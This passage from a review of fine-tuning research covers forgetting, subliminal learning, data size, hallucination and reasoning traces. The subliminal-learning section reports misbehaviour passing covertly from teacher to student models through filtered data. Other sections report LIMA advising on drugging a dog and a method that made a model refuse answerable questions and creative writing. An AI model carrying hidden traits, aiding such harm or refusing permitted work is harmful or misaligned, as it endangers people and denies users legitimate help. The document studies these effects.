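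They compared SFT on responses from a 70-billion-parameter teacher, SFT on the model's own responses, and RL. For the model's own responses, they sampled five per prompt before training and kept the correct ones. The table shows the average fall in percentage points for the two smaller models, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Model and training task | SFT, teacher's responses | SFT, own responses | RL |
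|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

RL caused almost no forgetting, even when the model learned more from it than from SFT. On Countdown, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 60.4 points from RL and 25.5 from SFT on the teacher's responses. A judge preferred the model's chat responses to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time before training, 42.0% after RL, and 0% after that SFT.

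Surprisingly, the table shows that a model's own responses often did no better than the teacher's. Data is on-policy only if it comes from the current model or a close copy, and Chen and colleagues had sampled these responses only once, before training. As training changed the model, the responses became less like what it would write. When the researchers had the two Qwen models write new responses at the start of each pass over the data, SFT on those responses matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on the teacher's, with little or no forgetting.

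Two other features of RL did not explain why it caused little forgetting. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference in most cases, and a simpler RL method that does not compare responses within a group caused about as little forgetting.

Their explanation of why on-policy data helps uses a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that the two training methods minimise it in opposite directions. If $P$ is the target distribution of responses and $Q$ is the model's, they are

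$$\text{SFT: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right] \qquad \text{RL: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[\log \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\right]$$

The SFT objective is an average over the target responses, so the model has to assign probability to all of them, even those very unlike its own writing, and that probability comes from the responses it would have given before. The RL objective is an average over responses the model already gives, so training mostly shifts probability among those.

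Chen and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which one bell curve stood for the model's existing knowledge and another for the new task. Learning the new task with SFT reduced the overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12, while RL left it largely intact. But when the simulated model had only one curve, RL caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. The explanation therefore depends on a real model being able to change one kind of behaviour separately from the rest.

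Each of these runs trained a small chat model on a single task. A general SFT dataset would probably cause less forgetting, because it gives the model practice at many tasks. The results apply most directly to developers who want to add one behaviour, such as a new kind of refusal, to a finished assistant.

### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits that its training data never mentions, which researchers call subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any output that contained anything else. They then took a copy of the original model, without the instruction about owls, and finetuned it on the numbers. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often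 than before. Teachers trained to misbehave passed on their misbehaviour in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues found the effect in ordinary prose. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences about other subjects. A judge model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. Training another copy of the model on the paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11, but had little or no effect for three other animals. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

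Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the parameters that teacher and student share. A teacher with a new trait differs from its base model by a small change in its parameters. Training a student from the same base to match the teacher's outputs, on any subject, moves the student's parameters in a similar direction. In their experiments, the trait did not pass between models with different starting parameters, so a shared base model seemed necessary.

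More recent evidence suggests that a shared base greatly strengthens subliminal learning but is not necessary for it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on number sequences under many settings. When teacher and student were the same model from the Pythia family, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 points. When teacher and student started from different parameters and saw their pretraining data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. A shared base gave no consistent advantage in on-policy distillation.

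Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a finetuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and it usually faded when the system prompt at test time differed from the one in training. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training all the parameters, but their model had only 160 million.

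Developers should still filter data by content to remove wrong answers and openly harmful text, but filtering can't show that the data is free of the teacher's traits. In some Pythia models, random numbers that matched how often the teacher used each number kept 40% to 92% of the effect, so there may be no single suspicious example. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. Testing the student also helps, but *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that the student may acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own, which a narrow test would miss.

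On-policy data automatically meets the shared-base condition. This matters little if the unaltered model writes its own training data, because it has no new trait to pass on. The risk is greater when a developer gives a copy of the model special instructions or extra training, then trains the original model on the copy's responses. NVIDIA's specialist models, for example, began as copies of the model that was later trained on their responses.

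## How many examples are needed, and how varied?

About a thousand examples can teach a strong base model to reply like an assistant. Accuracy on particular tasks, such as mathematics, keeps improving with many thousands more. Developers tend to use far more than a thousand examples. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning (2025)* gives a range of 300,000 to several million. Varied prompts usually help, though apparently less for mathematical reasoning than for chat. Extra examples can also do harm, especially when the responses state facts the model doesn't know.

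### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for small datasets. It proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Alignment then teaches the model which kind of text to write, or "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough.

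To test this, they finetuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no preference training or RL. They took 750 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a collection of academic tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses were all in one style. The examples totaled about 750,000 tokens, or 750 each, so the responses were mostly much longer than InstructGPT's.

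Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as the one from GPT-4 43% of the time, from Google's Bard 58% of the time, and from DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL, 65% of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model finetuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The other assistants' responses date from April 2023, so these figures don't show how a model finetuned on so few examples would compare with current assistants.

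LIMA was weaker on safety. Only 13 of its training prompts were toxic or malicious, each with a response that declined at least part of the request and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. For example, it recommended a medicine to a user who wanted to drug a neighbour's dog without anyone noticing.

### What alignment changes in a response

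In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in the answers, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower mostly related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". The factual content of the answers mostly appeared where the two models agreed.

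Counting the tokens on which the base and chat models differ probably understates the effect of alignment. The base model was given everything the chat model had written so far, so it only had to continue a reply that had already started well. The two models differed most in the first few tokens, where a single token can determine whether the reply is a refusal.

Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same behaviour without any training. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three example conversations before the user's question. On their own test, base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained with SFT, and Llama-2-70B-chat, trained with SFT and RL.

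### Tasks that keep improving with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested tasks that have correct answers. They finetuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. Performance rose roughly as a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

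Here $P$ is accuracy, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by 1.58. Accuracy therefore keeps rising, but each further gain takes more data than the last.

The researchers also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size, which was 7,500 problems for mathematics.

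They then trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task itself. The table shows each model's accuracy and how often GPT-4o preferred its responses. GPT-4o could also declare a tie.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge preferred LIMA data | Judge preferred task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
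| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong more often, though on multi-step questions it favoured the more accurate model. Much of the disagreement over the hypothesis arises because Zhou and colleagues measured which chat responses people preferred, while Raghavendra and colleagues measured how many answers were correct. A thousand examples can be enough to produce responses people prefer but far too few to produce accurate answers.

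The same problem affects LIMA's evidence that quantity matters little. A 7-billion-parameter model did not improve when its training set grew 16-fold, but LIMA measured improvement by ChatGPT's ratings of how helpful the responses were.

### How much of alignment is superficial?

Part of the dispute was over what "superficial" means. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) used the word for what a model can gain from changes to its output layer alone. The output layer is the last step of the computation and turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible token. They trained only that layer of two Llama 2 base models to reproduce the chat versions' token probabilities.

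By this definition, safety is the most superficial part of alignment. The altered models matched the chat versions on tests of harmful and toxic responses, but they recovered an average of 58% of the chat versions' gains in mathematics and 78% of the gains in truthfulness.

A small dataset won't make a model safe unless it demonstrates safe behaviour, even though that behaviour may take only a shallow change to the model. Finetuning on LIMA's examples raised Llama-2-7B's harm score from 3.84 to 4.63, while the chat version scored 1.00 (lower is better).

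Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured the amount of information needed to adapt a model. They defined the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use a model with parameters $\theta$. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of new parameters. Nobody can compute the minimum program length, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found.

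The base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little. For instruction following, the best results required programs of more than a megabyte.

These results fit both sides' evidence, because the information needed depends on the target score. A few hundred bytes can provide most of the improvement, while the last few points may take vastly more. But the measure doesn't include what it takes to find the program, and a developer may need a large dataset to find an adjustment that takes up very little space.

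Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether training after the base stage changes what a model represents or how it uses that information to answer. He asked six base models and their finetuned versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could tell the texts apart well, but the models themselves could not do so in their answers, and further training made those answers worse on average. But when the models were asked whether negated statements were true, further training corrected several base models that had answered poorly.

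In both cases the base models already had the relevant information, as the hypothesis predicts. But in the two models with published checkpoints for each stage, the change in authorship judgments happened during SFT and mainly involved the early layers, so it wasn't confined to the output layer.

### Variety of prompts

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of variety by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples from either Stack Exchange or wikiHow. Both sources had good responses, but every wikiHow prompt was a how-to question. The model gave significantly better responses when trained on the more varied Stack Exchange data, although the two sites differ in other ways.

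In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison. They drew sets of 10,000 examples from a pool of 117,000 and varied the diversity of the prompts or the responses in six ways. Fine-grained diversity in the responses was most strongly linked to performance, and maximizing it gave the best results. So varied prompts may not be enough if the responses all read alike.

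For mathematical reasoning, the number of different prompts seems to matter much less. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words (2026)* varied the number of problems while keeping the total at 64,000 reasoning traces. Training on 500 problems with 128 traces each gave almost the same average score as training on 16,000 problems with 4 each. One likely reason is that the problems all call for the same kind of response, so many solutions to a few of them can demonstrate the method. A general assistant also has to learn which kind of response suits each request, and 500 prompts could leave out many kinds.

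Narrow data can even make a model's behaviour worse outside the domain it covers. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing to a finetuning set. The model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgments of chat messages became inverted.

### Choosing examples by quality

Filtering raw text can make a model's answers clearly more helpful. Zhou and colleagues compared finetuning on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with finetuning on 2,000 unfiltered ones. The filters kept highly rated answers and removed those that were very short, very long, in the first person or dependent on other answers. Filtering raised the average helpfulness grade by half a point on a scale from 1 to 6.

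Automatic methods for choosing the best examples from a finished dataset have worked less well. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tried several on two datasets with millions of examples and found that almost none clearly beat a random choice. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, add that selection can cost more than training on the full dataset. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, at least one method, RDS, beat random selection, but many others did not. The worst examples have probably already been filtered out of a finished dataset, so a selection method has less to remove.

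*Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs (2025)* shows why methods for selecting examples should be compared with random selection. The model scored 34.0 when trained on all 13,500 training examples from Dolly and 36.4 when trained on 3,000 chosen at random, so a selection method could appear to work just because it made the dataset smaller. With 3,000 examples chosen by a method that spreads its choices across the dataset, the model scored 39.0, but with 6,000 the method did no better than random selection.

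### Mixing proportions

A small share of the data can have a large effect if it demonstrates something the rest lacks. LIMA's original 1,000 examples were all single-turn, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns across ten test conversations. Zhou and colleagues then trained a new version with 30 added multi-turn conversations, about 3% of the data, and it failed in 1 of 46 turns. But the 13 safety examples, 1.3% of the data, were evidently too few for reliable refusals.

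Giving a subject a larger share of the training data doesn't always improve performance in it. *Olmo 3* compared a baseline of 100,000 preference pairs, spread almost evenly across the available prompts, with sets that combined 50,000 pairs from this mixture and 50,000 from a single subject. Extra coding prompts lowered the coding scores. This was preference training, so the effect might differ in SFT, but the result still suggests that developers should test a mixture before they rely on it.

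### Facts the model doesn't know

Training responses can contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining. To test the effect, Gekhman and others (2024) sorted factual questions by whether the model already knew the answer, then varied the share of unknown facts in the finetuning data. The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, its tendency to hallucinate, or make false statements, rose linearly.

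Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They asked each question several times with different examples in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model was always right and unknown if it never was. They trained the model on 8,000 facts of each kind, then tested it on other facts it had known before training.

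A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the researchers trained it on known facts alone, its final accuracy was 96%.

The cause seems to be interference between similar facts. Teaching the model that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece led to mistakes about real cities such as Milan, but a million new facts about random strings of characters did almost no damage. If the cause were a learned habit of guessing, both kinds of fact should have done about the same damage.

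Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the damage by penalising the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself. Accuracy then fell by only about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Training only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, also protected old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones. Both methods also reduced forgetting when the researchers trained on 15,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca.

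SFT is an unreliable way to add knowledge. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models (2026)*, a finetuned model recalled none of the new entities with uncommon names. Raghavendra and colleagues had more success with 100 recent news events. They took a model already trained on multi-step questions and finetuned it on a question about each event. It then correctly answered 81% of those same questions and 55% of follow-up questions that required another step. Putting the event in the prompt instead raised these figures to 86% and 71%.

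### Training a model to say it doesn't know

A model can also give false answers about things it never knew, and preventing forgetting won't fix that. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) addressed this by removing claims the base model didn't seem to know from the training responses. For each claim, a teacher model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice. If the answers didn't consistently support the claim, the teacher removed it. If too little of the response remained, the teacher could replace it with a refusal.

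They applied this to 3,468 OpenAssistant examples and finetuned Qwen3-4B on the result. They then asked for short biographies of 500 people. After ordinary SFT, the model declined to write 4 of them, and Wikipedia supported 36% of the claims in the rest. After finetuning on the rewritten data, it declined 252 and the share of supported claims rose to 56%, but the total number of supported claims fell by about half.

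A second experiment shows that examples of refusing are not enough by themselves. Becker and colleagues used the same prompts each time, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but varied how many of the factual claims in the answers the base model knew. The finetuned model declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies when the base model had known all of the claims, 13 when it had known half, and 4 when it had known none. The refusals apparently had little effect when the other responses taught the model to state things it didn't know.

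The method also made the model refuse too often. On one set of questions, half of which involved invented concepts, the model declined 79% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 51% after ordinary SFT. But 37% of its refusals were to questions it could have answered, up from 32%. It also declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

A simpler approach is to replace factual responses with the base model's own, on the assumption that it will write only facts it has already learned. In the same biography test, 34% of claims had support, which was no improvement on ordinary SFT. A base model also makes things up, and this method doesn't check its responses.

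## For which tasks does it help to include reasoning in the response?

Reasoning traces in the training data clearly help with tasks that take several steps of calculation, such as school mathematics. On short classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, the results are mixed, and some models became less accurate than when trained on the answers alone. This may be because traces help with hard tasks in general, or because they help only when a model has to work out intermediate results and keep track of them.

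### An experiment on 18 tasks

*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares training with and without reasoning traces on 18 public datasets. Four contain mathematics problems and four contain common-sense or science questions. The other ten test language understanding through tasks such as classifying text by topic or sentiment, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and working out whom a pronoun refers to.

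GPT-3.5 wrote the traces, with up to ten tries at each question, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. They went through each dataset repeatedly until they had 20,000 examples, so a small dataset could contribute several traces for the same question. They then finetuned one copy of LLaMA-2-7B on the traces followed by the answers, and another on the answers alone.

In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. In the trace, 3 pages times 2 friends is 6 pages each time, which makes 12 pages a week and, multiplied by 52, 624 pages a year.

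Each model answered every test question ten times with some randomness, and its most frequent answer was scored. Training on traces raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four mathematics sets, including 50.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school problems. It also raised accuracy on two sets of science exam questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, with a larger gain on ARC-Challenge, the harder set.

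But accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. The model lost 9.2 points on QQP, where it judges whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. It lost only 0.2 points on CR, where it classifies reviews as positive or negative, and a drop that small could easily be noise. So traces probably did real harm on fewer than 11 tasks, though they often failed to help.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Zhu and colleagues took a model's confidence from its ten answers to a question, so if eight agreed, the confidence was 0.8. They then calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

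$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{Acc}(B_m) - \text{Conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in group $m$, and $M$ is the number of groups, which was ten. A lower ECE is better. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9, but it gets only 30 right, so the gap is 0.4. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.5 and it gets 18 right, so the gap is 0.05. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26.

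On 12 of the 18 tasks, the model trained on traces was better calibrated than the model trained on answers alone. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for the five tasks with the largest improvements. The base model had no finetuning, only examples in its prompt.

| Task | Base model, answering directly | Base model, reasoning first | Trained on answers alone | Trained on traces |
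|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.180 | 0.082 | 0.581 | 0.037 |
| MultiArith | 0.215 | 0.251 | 0.612 | 0.057 |
| ASDiv | 0.077 | 0.054 | 0.501 | 0.063 |
| SVAMP | 0.082 | 0.039 | 0.525 | 0.041 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.057 | 0.100 | 0.313 | 0.096 |

Training on answers alone made the model badly overconfident, and training on reasoning traces prevented most of that overconfidence. On three tasks, the model trained on traces had a lower expected calibration error than the base model when both reasoned first. On ARC-Challenge, however, the base model was best calibrated when it answered directly.

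Zhu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the way training lowers the loss. Once a model predicts the right answer, training can reduce the loss further by pushing that answer's probability towards 1, whether or not the model should be so certain. If a response contains a reasoning trace, much of the loss comes from the trace, so training pushes the answer's probability up less strongly. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

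They also found that calibration and accuracy improved together. If $\Delta\text{Acc}$ is the gain in accuracy from training on traces and $\Delta\text{ECE}$ is the reduction in calibration error, the best-fitting line is

$$\Delta\text{ECE} = 0.7479\,\Delta\text{Acc} + 0.0456$$

Both gains are fractions, so an accuracy gain of 0.1 is 10 percentage points. The line predicts that calibration improves unless accuracy falls by more than about 6 percentage points, which fits the finding that calibration improved on more tasks than accuracy did.

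The correlation across tasks was 0.97, and Zhu and colleagues think this is because task difficulty drives both gains. But the two measures are also linked by definition. If a model is overconfident in every group, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. If average confidence stayed at 0.8, raising accuracy from 0.2 to 0.7 would cut the ECE from 0.6 to 0.1. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of a common cause.

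### Can difficulty predict the gain?

To predict which tasks need traces, Zhu and colleagues tried three measures of difficulty: the average length of GPT-3.5's traces for a task, the average length of the LLaMA-2 base model's traces, and the accuracy of the model trained on answers alone.

The lengths of LLaMA-2's traces had a correlation of 0.71 with the gain in accuracy. The fitted line is

$$\Delta\text{Acc} = 0.0029 \times \text{length} - 0.5567$$

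This predicts a gain only when the average trace is longer than about 192 units. It predicts a gain of 31 points at a length of 300 and a loss of 12 points at a length of 150.

The paper doesn't state the unit of its threshold, but it is probably characters. Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's traces have an average length of 231 on WiC, a test of word meanings, and 233 on Winogrande, a test of pronouns. In another experiment, they report averages of 55 and 32 tokens for the same two tasks. If the unit is characters, the threshold is about 30 words, and a developer who took it for tokens would set it several times too high.

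The threshold also doesn't transfer to another model's traces. The lengths of GPT-3.5's traces had almost no correlation with the gain (0.001). The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 had trained on similar mathematics problems, which could have affected how much it wrote about them. However, they had found that on seven of the datasets these lengths closely followed an established measure of difficulty. If both do measure difficulty, the fact that neither predicts the gain is evidence against difficulty as the explanation.

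Accuracy after training on answers alone gave the best prediction, with a correlation of 0.93 in size. The paper prints the fitted line as

$$\Delta\text{Acc} = 0.8031 \times \text{Acc}_{\text{FT}} + 0.6730$$

where $\text{Acc}_{\text{FT}}$ is that accuracy. The first sign must be wrong. As printed, the formula predicts a gain of at least 67 points on every task, with the largest gains on the easiest ones, while the text and the graph show larger gains on harder tasks. The graph's accuracy axis runs backwards, which may explain the slip. With a minus sign in front of 0.8031, the formula predicts a gain whenever accuracy from answers alone is below about 84%.

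Even the corrected formula makes difficulty look more predictive than it is. The gain is the accuracy after training on traces minus the accuracy after training on answers alone, and that second accuracy is also the measure of difficulty. If the model trained on answers alone happens to do badly on a task, the task looks harder and the gain looks larger. A model that already scores 95% can also gain at most 5 points. The length formula avoids this problem, but it accounts for only about half of the variation between tasks, and the four mathematics sets strongly influence it because their gains were large.

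Zhu and colleagues checked both relationships on two more datasets, one about whether film reviews are subjective and one about tracking coin flips. The results were consistent with the trends, but two datasets are too few to establish how well the formulas work on new tasks.

### How far the result holds

The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with Qwen-7B, the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B, and LLaMA-2-13B. They also replaced GPT-3.5's traces with ones from Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini, and had two more people write the prompts for generating traces. In each case, traces still helped performance on some tasks and hurt it on others.

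The training settings affected the size of the harm. When the researchers searched for the best learning rate and number of passes, the drop on QQP shrank from 9.2 points to 4.7, while the gain on GSM8K stayed at 50.9. A developer who chose these settings poorly could therefore wrongly decide to leave traces out.

The researchers also mixed several tasks in one training set, which is closer to how developers train an assistant. Some mixtures contained only tasks where traces had helped or only tasks where they had hurt, and one contained all the tasks. On the three tests they reported (QQP, CR and GSM8K), traces helped or hurt the same tasks as in single-task training. This somewhat supports their suggestion that developers could vary the reasoning by task in general alignment data, although a mixture of school problems and classification tasks is still much narrower than such data.

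All these models are small and old by current standards. Zhu and colleagues did the work in January 2024 and published it in May 2025. The traces also came from other models. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that a student model learns better from reasoning that resembles its own, so traces in the student's style might have done less harm.

### Why traces can do harm

A reasoning trace can affect accuracy through its content or through the extra tokens it puts before the answer. To separate these effects, Zhu and colleagues replaced the traces for WiC, QQP and Winogrande with blank tokens, matching the average trace length for each task. Accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone. They concluded that the content of the traces had lowered accuracy, rather than the format or the extra computation.

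The harm could come from misleading content in the reasoning, or from reasoning tokens drawing the training signal away from the answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the blank tokens formed the same sequence in every example for a task and so, unlike real reasoning, would soon have added almost nothing to the loss.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) tested several ways of training on rationales for tasks such as sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection. Most did worse than training on labels alone. The one method that consistently did better computed separate losses for the label and the rationale, so a long rationale could not outweigh the label.

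*Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) went further and left the reasoning tokens out of the loss. The researchers finetuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to use software tools, computing the loss only on the tool calls and final answers. Both models did better on every reported measure than when the loss also covered the reasoning. Shi and colleagues had found that removing the loss on reasoning tokens could ruin the structure of a model's output. The Qwen3.5 models could already produce reasoning in the right format before finetuning, which may be why they didn't need to learn it from the data.

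Zhu and colleagues also examined 100 questions that the model trained on traces got wrong and the model trained on answers alone got right. The table shows how they classified the errors.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning was illogical | 57% | Asked whether Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter because Jeffrey or Hunter wakes up late, the model chose Hunter. |
| The reasoning missed the point | 18% | A news item said that a computer company had postponed its user conference. The model concentrated on the company's decision and chose "business" instead of "science and technology". |
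| The reasoning only repeated the question | 23% | For a question about a baseball player's position, the model restated the question and chose "entity" instead of "human being". |
| The answer contradicted the reasoning | 2% | The model reasoned that a law-abiding man had a restraining order against him, then named the other man. |

In 98 of the 100 cases, the model followed its reasoning to the wrong answer or wrote reasoning that added nothing. The news and baseball examples also suggest why answers alone can work better for classification. Whether a story about a computer company's conference belongs under business or technology depends partly on how the dataset's creators chose to label such stories. A model can learn that convention from thousands of labels, but it can't work it out by reasoning about the story. However, the researchers didn't examine the opposite cases, in which only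 the model trained on traces was right, so the percentages describe the ways traces fail but don't measure how often they fail.

The training traces seemed sound. GPT-4o checked 360 of them, 20 from each dataset, and judged only one unhelpful, and a human reviewer disagreed with that judgment. This may have been an easy test to pass, since GPT-4o had seen the right answers.

In a further experiment, the researchers cut reasoning traces off at different points and had the model answer 100 times from each point. In their example, the probability of the right answer mostly fluctuated and then jumped once, near a few particular words, instead of rising steadily as they had expected. Much of that trace apparently didn't bring the model closer to the answer, even though SFT would have trained the model to reproduce all of it.

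### Asking for reasoning without training

Evidence from prompting helps separate the effect of a task's type from the effect of its difficulty. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of prompting a model to reason before answering. They did no training, so their results concern when reasoning is useful, not whether a model should learn it from demonstrations.

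*To CoT or not to CoT?* compiles 1,218 comparisons between reasoning first and answering directly, from 110 papers presented at three conferences in 2024. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols or following an algorithm, 12.3 on mathematics, and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Reasoning raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, but it helped little or not at all on common-sense questions, language understanding or reading comprehension. The benefit was closely tied to calculation on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, where up to 95% of the total improvement came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's response.

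Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out which part of the reasoning helped. A model first wrote a short program as a plan for solving a mathematics problem. Then it either gave the answer directly, worked through the plan step by step, or passed the plan to a computer to run. Planning usually explained little of the improvement. Most came from carrying out the steps and keeping track of the results, which the computer usually did better than the model. For such tasks, a demonstration of how to call a calculator or run code may be more useful than a written calculation.

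They also tested long, open-ended responses, which are closer to an assistant's ordinary work. The models planned each response before writing it, and a judge saw only the final version. Planning improved the responses only mildly, even though the prompts included many reasoning questions.

### Difficulty or calculation?

Both studies find that reasoning traces help with mathematics, but they explain this differently. Zhu and colleagues think traces help when a task is hard, while Sprague and colleagues think they help when a task has steps to carry out. Mathematics problems usually fit both descriptions.

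The ARC science questions help more in distinguishing between the explanations. Training on GPT-3.5's reasoning traces raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on these questions, but Sprague and colleagues found almost no benefit from asking newer models to reason about them. This difference would make sense if the benefit depends on how hard the questions are for a particular model. It could also arise because one result comes from training and the other from prompting, since LLaMA-2-7B may have learned useful facts from the traces.

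The results on pronoun questions better fit the explanation that reasoning helps with calculation. Winogrande was designed to be hard for language models, and GPT-3.5's reasoning traces for it were about as long as those for several other tasks, but training on them lowered accuracy. Working out what a pronoun refers to doesn't require computing intermediate results.

In Zhu and colleagues' prompting test, reasoning also failed to help GPT-3.5 on some tasks, and difficulty predicted the gains less well than it had in training. The most likely explanation is that traces help most when a model can't reach the answer directly and writing out the steps makes it easier. A developer can test for this by comparing the model's answers with and without reasoning before collecting any traces. Testing within a subject is better than choosing whole subjects, because a broad exam like MMLU contains some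 questions where reasoning helps and others where it doesn't.

### When classification and judgement benefit

Explanations sometimes help with classification. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes two early studies. In 2007, Zaidan and others had people mark the parts of a text that supported its label, and a sentiment classifier trained with these marks did better than one trained on labels alone. In 2018, Camburu and others trained a model to decide whether one sentence followed from another and then explain why. Its accuracy stayed about the same. The explanation came after the label, so it could not mislead the model.

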